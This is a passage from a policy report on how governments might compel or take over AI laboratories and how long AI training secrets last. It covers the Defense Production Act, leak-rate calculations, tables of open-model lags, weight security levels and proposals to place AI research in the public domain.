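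The directive stopped a commercial product within a day, much faster than the Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems. But it gave officials no copy of the model and no say in how Anthropic would train the next one. It would have been harder to fight in court than the Pentagon's action, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law Lin used to review the Pentagon's reasoning. Anthropic could still have argued that the directive was unconstitutional or went beyond the export law.

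The directive also shows that a voluntary review gives a developer little protection. A company may let officials test its model, release it with their knowledge and still face an export order when someone finds a flaw. The threat of such an order gives developers a reason to take part in the review, since they would rather hear about a problem before customers depend on the model.

### What could the Defense Production Act compel?

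Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, when the government wanted factories to make military goods ahead of civilian ones. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have since turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

Title I is the compulsory part of the Act. An official places a "rated order", a paid contract with a priority rating, and the company must normally accept it and fill it before its other orders. Suppliers must also give priority to any parts the company needs to fill it. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A company that obeys is not liable for damages to customers whose orders it delays as a result.

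The Pentagon would have a strong case under the Defense Production Act if it only wanted more of something Anthropic already sells, such as faster service on Claude Gov. But Hegseth wanted the same model without two of its contractual limits. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item ordered. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is a regular term, and the Pentagon could respond that a supplier can't avoid the Act by writing its objections into its terms.

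Anthropic's case would be stronger if the Pentagon ordered it to train a new version of Claude without certain refusals, because no such product exists. The company could also argue that forcing it to write something violates the First Amendment. Courts have not settled this question. In 2016 the FBI tried to use a different law to make Apple write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and Apple made a similar argument. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

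The same rules make it difficult for the government to demand an unreleased model. A supplier can normally refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The Commerce Department can override this exception, but the company could then ask a court to decide whether Congress intended to grant such broad power.

A later part of the Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, may matter more for the control of research. In October 2023, President Biden used this power to require developers to report on their largest training runs (above 10²⁶ operations) and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could require similar reports about training methods, and the government would then hold descriptions of secret methods that it could not freely publish.

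Most of the powers in the Defense Production Act expire unless Congress renews them, though a few provisions are permanent. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the next expiry date.

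Congress extended the Defense Production Act in time. On 2 September President Trump signed a law that funds the government until 11 December 2026 and extends various programmes (White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026)). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among them. The extension probably also ends on 11 December, because an August draft by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) gave that date for neighbouring programmes. In October the administration was using the Act to support fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

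If the Act lapsed again, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, but companies would still have to carry out existing ones (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). A longer-term bill, the DPA Modernization Act, passed a House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April. The bill would let more officials collect information, including on how agencies plan to use the Act (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

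### Shares, vetoes and seizure

A government can also gain influence over a company by owning part of it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel in grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives taxpayers a share of any profit but officials little say over Intel's research.

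A single share with the right terms can give a government control over some of a company's major decisions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. A similar share in an AI laboratory could carry a veto over releasing weights, selling the company or moving research abroad. China has used small stakes in this way. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

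Public shareholding would also change the government's incentives. If the government owns part of one laboratory, it profits when that laboratory wins contracts and loses money when a regulator delays its product. That is a reason to put the shares in an independent fund, but this would make them less useful to a president who wanted to direct the research.

Nationalisation goes further and transfers the whole company to the state. In the United States, a president generally cannot do this alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike and told the companies' executives to keep running them for the government. In June, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power.

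At the time, the Defense Production Act contained a power to requisition property, but Truman had not followed its procedures. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. An older defence law still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and a government lawyer would have to persuade a court that that phrase includes a language model.

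Congress could pass a new law allowing the government to take over AI companies, but the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which normally means the market price. Weights, patents and data centres are all property, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can be property too. The government would therefore owe compensation even if it took only the training method and left the company in private hands. Patented inventions are cheaper to use because a federal statute already lets the government use them without the owner's permission, and the owner can only sue for reasonable payment.

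Britain has shown that a state can command a company without buying it. In April 2025 Parliament met on a Saturday to pass an emergency law that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close its blast furnaces. Officials could order raw materials and have the staff keep the furnaces running while the owner kept its shares. Parliament could pass a similar law for an AI laboratory in a day, and British courts could not strike it down as the US Supreme Court struck down Truman's order. The comparison is limited, however, because a blast furnace needs the same materials and skills every month, while an AI laboratory has to keep making discoveries.

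### The case for a state-led project

Some people want the government to bring the leading laboratories into one national project before a crisis forces it to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm, made the best-known argument for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and then become far more capable than people. He argued that whoever controls such systems will have a decisive military advantage, and that private laboratories cannot keep the weights and the key algorithmic insights from Chinese spies. He thought the government would have to step in by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and pressure like those that shape the defence industry, with the laboratories formally agreeing to join.

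Aschenbrenner also argued that decisions of this importance belong in a constitutional chain of command, under an elected president who answers to voters, courts and Congress, rather than with the unelected head of a laboratory. He added that a single project could slow down and test a dangerous system, since it would have no American competitor to beat. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended funding a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

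Linwei Ding's theft of Google's files supports the security argument for a state-led project, but it is stronger evidence for better security, which the government could pay for or require without running the laboratories. The spies in the wartime atomic programme show that state control does not stop leaks by scientists who know the whole design.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposes such a project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would try to stop the United States from building a weapon it could not match. A national project would need huge data centres that satellites can photograph, and China could respond with cyberattacks or physical sabotage. They therefore expected an open bid for dominance to cause a dangerous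 confrontation before it gave the United States an advantage.

This objection depends on how Beijing would see a national project compared with what American companies are already doing. They are building the same data centres in public, and China could sabotage those too. But a government project would make the purpose plainer and give Chinese officials fewer reasons to think that competing companies and cautious investors might slow the work down.

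In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concluded that merging Western AI laboratories into one project would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. When there are several companies, customers and employees can leave one for another, and each company has a motive to expose the others' misconduct. A single project would give the same few officials control of both the strongest models and the agencies that are supposed to supervise them. Hadshar and colleagues found the effect on security less clear, since one project is easier to guard but also a more valuable target.

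The dispute over Claude gives some evidence on both sides. The Pentagon could argue that it shows private executives limiting what an elected government may lawfully do. But Anthropic's refusal worked only because the company was separate from the government, and Lin found that officials broke the law in their response. In a single national project, a manager who objected to mass surveillance could resign or complain to Congress, but she could not withhold the model. People who trust courts and legislators to restrain the executive in time will worry less about this.

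The case for a single project is strongest if a short lead would decide a war and private companies cannot protect that lead, but neither has been shown. A government can also get some of the benefits with milder powers, such as security requirements and outside testing, which are easier to reverse.

### What if the staff leave?

A government that nationalised a laboratory could run the existing models for as long as it had the chips, but it would need the researchers and their tacit knowledge to build the next model.

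If the US government seized an AI company, it could not simply order the staff to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California's ban on non-compete clauses lets ordinary employees join a rival the next day. A seizure could provoke a threat of mass resignation like the one at OpenAI after Sam Altman's dismissal, especially among researchers who object to military work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, some resigned, and Google let the contract expire.

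The loss would grow over time. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier invented example, a seized laboratory that stopped finding new ideas would need three times as much compute as its rivals after one year and nine times as much after two. The rivals might also have hired the people who left. Seizing every American laboratory at once would still leave foreign rivals.

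Officials could try to keep researchers by leaving the company's pay and managers in place, as Truman did with the steel mills, rather than imposing the low salaries of the civil service. Researchers might also stay out of patriotism or because the government had the best computers, much as physicists joined the wartime atomic programme. Secrecy agreements could restrict what departing researchers disclose, but not their use of general skills. Requiring security clearances, however, would drive out many foreign researchers. The June directive had already barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models.

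In wartime Congress could go further and draft researchers. The Supreme Court has held since 1918 that military conscription does not violate the Thirteenth Amendment, and in 1950 Congress passed a special draft for doctors. But an army would find it much harder to tell whether a drafted researcher was withholding her best idea than to see whether a drafted doctor was treating patients.

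## How long can an AI secret be kept?

A laboratory, or a government that has taken one over, gains from a secret training method only until a competitor obtains it or finds something equally good. How long that takes depends on how many people know the method, how much the finished product reveals about it and how many outsiders are looking for the same thing.

### How an unpublished idea gets out

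Secrets most often get out when a researcher changes jobs, because she remembers what she learned. Outsiders can also steal them by breaking into a company's computers, and insiders can copy files, as Linwei Ding did at Google. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #192* that in autumn 2026 security testers got into Anthropic's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, through flaws in other companies' software. A spy with the same access could have read whatever researchers discussed there without accessing the model weights. Zvi also reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug.

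Companies also leak secrets by accident. In spring 2026, Anthropic leaked the existence of an unreleased model called Mythos and the full source code of its programming tool Claude Code, as Zvi described in *AI #162*. Neither leak revealed a training method, but competitors learned that Anthropic believed it had made a large advance.

Customers can learn part of a model's design by using it. They can measure its speed and price and guess its size from them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) worked out the internal width of two older OpenAI models through ordinary paid access for less than $20. The width is a small part of the recipe, but OpenAI had stopped publishing such details. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, a guide from the law firm Steptoe, warns that competitors are getting better at this kind of reverse engineering and that the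 European Union's AI Act requires disclosures that can undermine secrecy.

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, copying some of its abilities without learning how its developer produced them. A laboratory can ban customers who appear to be collecting training examples, but it can't sell access to a model without answering customers' questions. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #193* named OpenAI's Astra as the new favourite target of fraudulent distillation.

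The remaining route is independent discovery, which no amount of security can prevent.

### A leak calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the number of people who know a secret affects how long it lasts. Suppose 50 people know it. Each year a tenth of them change jobs, and one in twenty of those who leave reveals it, so each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking it per year. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. The chance that the secret is still kept falls to 50% after ln 2 / (−50 × ln 0.995), or about 2.8 years.

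The last two columns of the table add a 10% chance each year that a spy gets into the system everyone uses to discuss the idea.

| People who know | Yearly chance of a leak | Survival falls to half after | Yearly chance with the spy | Survival falls to half after, with the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13.8 years | 14% | 4.5 years |
| 50 | 22% | 2.8 years | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 500 | 92% | 3.3 months | 93% | 3.2 months |

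Limiting a secret to ten people greatly reduces the risk that one of them will leak it, but does much less to prevent a leak through a chat system they all use. If 500 people know a secret, a spy adds little to the risk, because somebody will probably talk anyway.

The assumption that people leak independently is doubtful for other reasons too. Researchers leave in groups, follow a respected colleague or receive offers from the same rival in the same month. Suppose that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a rival's hiring campaign raises each person's chance to 5%. The average per person is still 0.5% a year. With 50 people, a leak is 92% likely in the bad year and impossible in the others, so the average yearly chance is about 9%, compared with 22% if people leaked independently. The chance is lower because the leaks are concentrated in one year, and the first is enough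 to end the secret.

Nobody knows how often AI researchers leak secrets. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) estimated a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year from a few exposed conspiracies, including the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. At that rate, the chance that any of 50 people would leak a secret within a year is about 0.02%. But Grimes counted everyone who might have known the secret, and he counted only public disclosures. An AI researcher can end a laboratory's advantage by telling one competitor, who then also has a reason to keep the secret.

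### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers can measure how long others take to match a released model, though they cannot observe how long laboratories keep their secrets. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. For each day between January and May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six months under a stricter criterion that required the open model's estimated score to be higher. Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

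Epoch says the true gap is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve a degraded version.

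In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and in attacks on simulated computer networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the second result because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may just be unable to follow a long plan.

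The American testing centre CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on a broad set of tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | Many subjects | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
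| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Many subjects | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it sees the gap narrowing. It warns that this trend does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in capability it has seen. The next strong open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a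 wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of a model that refuses most hacking requests, since those outputs would contain few examples of hacking to learn from.

### Why a lag is not the lifetime of a secret

These lags begin when a company releases a model, but the company may have discovered the method long before. They end when somebody else gets a similar score, which they can do without the same method by using more computing power, a different idea or distillation.

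Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method in January and releases a model built with it in September. An employee takes the method to a rival in March, but the rival needs until the following January to get the chips and train its own model. Outsiders see a four-month lag between the two models, although the method stayed secret for only two months. If the rival instead never learns the method, but distils the September model and matches its scores by January, the lag is still four months, yet the method remains secret and the laboratory can use it to train its next model.

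Each measured lag also reflects dozens of ideas, some of them public. A government can therefore use the figures, as AISI does, to estimate how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards, but they are much less useful for estimating how long a company can keep one idea secret.

### From o1 to R1

The best-documented recent race is between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model's answers improved with more training and more time to think, but it did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from learning from it.

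DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview, and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. On DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* finds that R1 did not fully catch up on a test of unusual machine-learning problems. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1, whereas people did with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. That claim is too sweeping to be literally true, but a contest score is a poor guide to whether a company would pay for a model.

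OpenAI's secret may be older than these 130 days. In November 2023 Reuters reported an internal project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems. Reuters later linked Q* to the work behind o1. If Q* was an early version of the same idea, OpenAI had the idea at least ten months before showing anything to the public and fourteen months before R1.

Competitors learned from the announcement of o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning was worth paying for. Suppose a company could try this for $5 million and would bring in $30 million if it worked. If its managers think the chance of success is 10%, they expect to lose $2 million and will probably spend the money on something else. If a rival's product raises their estimate to 80%, they expect to gain $19 million. They now know which experiment to pay for and that they should persist when the first attempts fail,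 even though no engineer has told them how to do it.

Nobody can know how much time o1's example saved DeepSeek, because we can't observe when it would have built R1 without o1. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and had already used it on mathematics, so it was working in the right direction. That suggests o1 saved it months rather than years, similar to the roughly six months that Cottier estimated GPT-3's example saved DeepMind and Google. Other companies were close too. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model eight days after DeepSeek's preview, and Google followed in December.

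Distillation is another possible explanation for DeepSeek's speed. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though web pages used to train its base model may have contained some OpenAI text. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from o1's ordinary answers.

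### How often do people make the same discovery?

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, which it had also trained with reinforcement learning. Both companies had concluded that a simple reward for correct answers worked and that they did not need several more complicated techniques then popular.

Researchers often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the necessary parts. Robert Merton, the sociologist who described the norms of open science, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He thought that multiple discovery was the norm, and that many discoveries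 seem to have been made by one person only because others gave up when they read the published result.

Merton's argument matters for secrecy because hiding a result does not stop others from looking for it. The historian Derek de Solla Price gave a simple model of multiple discovery in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). A thousand men each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, no one reaches for 368 of the apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, two for each of 184, and three for each of 61. Merton's collection of 264 multiple discoveries included 179 made by two people and 51 made by three, close to the model's 184 and 61.

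In this model, a researcher who makes a discovery has a 37% chance of being the only one to have pursued it. If the number of researchers doubles, the chance falls to 14%. Secrecy does nothing to steer rivals away from the same discovery, because it keeps them from seeing what others are working on.

The agreement with Merton's figures is weaker evidence than it looks. His collection left out discoveries with a single author, and Price chose the number of apples. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected to lists like Ogburn and Thomas's because they group different inventions under a general name such as "steamboat". Real ideas also differ in how hard they are to discover. In about a fifth of the multiple discoveries in Merton's collection, people made the same discovery within a year of each other, but in about a third they made it ten or more years apart.

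Modern studies define a match more strictly. In *Idea Twins* (2020), Michaël Bikard found hundreds of pairs of papers by looking for articles that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, as if for the same finding. In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied teams of biologists working out the structure of the same protein. A team that lost the race was only 2.5% less likely to publish, and its paper received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. In such races the loser has usually done most of the work by the time the winner announces the result, so a winner who kept silent would have hidden it only briefly. But these biologists knew which protein's structure they were looking for, whereas an AI researcher may not know that a useful method exists.

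Independent discovery limits what a laboratory can gain from better security. Suppose there is an even chance each year that a competitor finds the method independently. The secret known to 50 people in the earlier example then has a half-life of about nine months instead of 2.8 years. Reducing the number of people to ten extends this only to about eleven months.

### Guarding a file and guarding a sentence

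Weights are easier to guard than insights because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. If the company limits the traffic leaving its data centre to one megabyte per second, a thief needs 23 days to send the whole file. The method that produced the model may fit in a sentence of a hundred characters, which someone could send in a ten-thousandth of a second at the same rate, or memorise.

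Anthropic announced limits on outgoing network traffic in May 2025 to make its model weights harder to steal. A thief could partly get around such limits by compressing the weights to a quarter of their size and accepting a somewhat worse model, but even six days of unusual traffic would give security staff a chance to notice.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

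| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
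| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable services | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can reach them and making the approved ways of using a model hard to abuse. According to the report, no company could reach SL5, its highest security level, with existing methods, and reaching it would require help from governments.

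These measures work because employees can run experiments on a model through a controlled system that prevents them from copying its weights. Training methods are harder to protect because employees have to understand a method to improve it. A company can limit leaks by giving each team only part of the method, as the managers of the Manhattan Project did, but this slows research because researchers who cannot see one another's results will repeat failures and miss ways to combine their ideas.

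Aschenbrenner considered research insights at least as important as model weights. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs* of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that laboratories' secrets would become America's most important defence secrets and should be protected like the plans for a stealth bomber. A thief with few chips would still prefer the weights, but they provide only one finished model that will soon be out of date. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

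Even people who do not care which laboratory wins may have a reason to oppose espionage. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that espionage tends to shrink the leader's lead, which leaves it less time for safety, and to make competitors more hostile to one another.

### Could AI rediscover what companies hide?

Joshua Achiam worked at OpenAI from 2017 and was its "chief futurist" from February to July 2026, according to Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*. In a talk published on 13 November 2026, he said that secrecy would become a less effective defence. The Japanese outlet ITmedia explains that this is because a company with AI that can do research can work out a rival's technology without stealing it. ITmedia adds that AI has already arrived at unpublished scientific findings on its own.

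Price's comparison of scientists to people picking apples from the same tree makes the argument plausible. Millions of AI researchers would be like millions more pickers. They might be less useful than their number suggests, since copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, but they would make it harder for anyone to keep the obvious ideas secret.

It is hard to confirm that an AI has rediscovered something rather than learned it in training. In September 2026, critics accused OpenAI of drawing on other people's research in a mathematical breakthrough, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Týden s technologiemi*. A model's training data may have included a draft, a lecture or a user's question without its developer knowing. The difference hardly matters to the secret's owner, because the information is no longer secret in either case.

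The claim is strongest where answers are easy to check. A computer can check a proof written in Lean in minutes, and running a program shows whether it reproduces a competitor's feature. *Can You Actually Keep It Secret*, by the patent law firm SLW, argues that cheap AI is already making reverse engineering much easier. Testing a training method, however, requires expensive experiments. In the earlier example of twenty plausible ideas, an AI system could list all twenty in an afternoon, but the company running it would still have to spend $21 million on average to find the one that works.

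Rediscovery could also weaken legal protection for secrets. American law protects a trade secret only if outsiders cannot readily work it out by proper means. The lawyer John Marsh told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), that AI will lead courts to consider more information too easy to obtain to protect. A defendant who stole a method might then argue that any competent AI could have produced it. Legal scholars, including Sprankling in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, are also asking who owns a secret that an AI discovered.

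But Achiam's argument assumes that competitors have research models of similar quality. Suppose a leader finds four important ideas a year and its rival is four ideas behind, so that each idea stays secret for a year. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the rival finds each idea about five weeks after the leader. Secrets would then be short-lived, as Achiam argues, but the leader would still be four ideas ahead.

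Now suppose the leader keeps its best research model private. The leader works ten times as fast as before, while the rival, using models that anyone can buy, works five times as fast. After a year the leader is 24 ideas ahead. At its current pace, the rival will need another 14 months to reach the leader's latest idea, so secrets last longer than before either company had AI.

Laboratories already hold back strong models. Anthropic at first used Mythos only internally, and OpenAI did not release the model that wrote its 722 mathematics manuscripts. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research and speed up progress considerably within a year or two. According to Zvi, Anthropic told investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company in that position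 has a commercial reason to delay selling its best research model, but it would lose revenue that would help pay for chips.

Automated research would also reduce the number of people who could leak secrets. If AI systems ran most of the experiments, ten people might be enough to supervise work that now involves 500. Much of the laboratory's advantage would then lie in the weights of its research model, which are easier to guard than an idea. But a thief who obtained those weights and enough chips could use them to rediscover many of the laboratory's secret ideas.

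## Should powerful AI research be placed in the public domain?

Laboratories eventually lose many of their secrets, but by then they may have built a long lead. Some people therefore want everyone to be free to use powerful AI research from the start, though they disagree about which parts.

### Four proposals

| What becomes public | What other people can do | What they still need | Can the owner reverse the decision? |
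|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Use the method in their own training runs | Code, data, computers and skilled staff | No |
| Code and data | Repeat the training run or change it | Computers and skilled staff | No, once others have copies |
| Model weights | Run the finished model and adapt it | Suitable hardware | No, once others have copies |
| The capacity to train | Apply for time on public computers | An approved project | Yes, officials can refuse users or end the funding |

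Unlike ideas, code and weights, a public data centre has limited capacity, so somebody has to decide who may use it.

Developers who release code or weights rarely give up every right. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use if people keep the copyright notice. Meta's licence for Llama required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Openness also comes in degrees. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that even the most open laboratories could be more open, for example by leaving webcams and microphones on so that outsiders could follow their meetings.

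### Publishing an idea so that nobody can patent it

A researcher who wants everyone to be able to use her method can prevent others who discover it from patenting it by *defensive publication*, which means describing the method publicly in enough detail for a skilled engineer to carry it out. American law bars patents on inventions already described in a publication available to the public (Ehler, 2023). IBM published a bulletin for this purpose from 1958 to 1998, and American patents have cited it more than 48,000 times.

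Defensive publication works only if patent examiners find the description. *The USPTO's Prior Art Archive and Its Implications for Defensive Publication*, by the law firm Fish & Richardson, notes that much existing knowledge about software is in user manuals and marketing material, where examiners may miss it. Publication also does not affect a patent that somebody applied for earlier. The researcher herself can still apply for an American patent within a year of publishing, so readers cannot be sure she has given the idea away.

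A researcher who places her work in the public domain also cannot make anyone share improvements to it. Suppose she publishes a method that halves the cost of training, and a company improves it until the cost falls to a third. The company may keep its improvement secret or patent it, and she has no right left to stop it. The public Human Genome Project accepted this possibility. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's data-sharing rules, quotes a 1998 statement by an official that researchers who added enough value to a public gene sequence might file for a patent.

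An inventor who puts her work in the public domain gives up the patent or copyright she would need to set conditions on its use. Programmers who want improvements shared instead use licences such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to release its source code. These licences rest on copyright, so a company can avoid the requirement by writing its own program. Under the ordinary GPL, a company also does not have to release its source code if it runs the modified program only on its own servers, as AI companies usually do. The Defensive Patent License, which two Berkeley lawyers introduced in 2013, applies a similar idea to patents. Its members license all their patents to one another for free but can still sue outsiders.

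### The argument for openness

People who favour openness usually argue first that others can reuse published research, which is the gain to society that Arrow described. If research is kept secret, others have to pay for the same work again. Taxpayers also funded much of the university research that AI companies built on, and supporters of openness object to making the public pay again for the results.

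Supporters of openness also distrust research that outsiders cannot criticise. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy may help a country briefly but protects mistakes and corruption from exposure. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, a review of the essay, notes that many of its arguments apply well beyond technology. Bostrom similarly argues that AI developers can test how capable a model is but get less objective feedback about its safety, so they can deceive themselves about safety more easily. Outside researchers might therefore contribute more to safety than to capability.

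The strongest political argument for placing powerful AI research in the public domain is that it could keep a small group from gaining overwhelming power. Krakovna writes in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to build human-level AI and determine its values. When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, he said he wanted to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" for this reason.

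### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

Economists can test the claim about reuse by counting later inventions. The best test involves the Bell System, which dominated American telephony and owned Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor. In 1949 the US government sued to break up Bell's monopoly. A settlement in January 1956 left the company intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all American patents then in force, without charge.

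*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had received as many citations before the lawsuit. The two groups gained citations at the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents began gaining citations faster in 1955, after the company had offered to license them, and the difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

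Free licensing increased citations by 17% over the first five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6% among large, old companies. Watzinger and colleagues think this is because small companies had found it harder to negotiate licences. The patents that other companies filed as a result of free licensing may have been worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

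The gain did not extend to telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could use Bell's inventions for free but still had hardly anyone to sell to. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) still found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

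Bell's patents were already public documents, so the settlement removed fees and negotiations but revealed no secrets. Placing a secret training method in the public domain would do more, because competitors would learn the method as well as gain the right to use it. The settlement also did little to discourage Bell's research, probably because regulators allowed the company a steady return on its investment. An AI laboratory has no such guarantee and might spend less on research if it had to share every result. The study is good evidence that free access helps small inventors, but it does not show how much research private companies would still fund if they had to share the results.

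### Genes that one company held for two years

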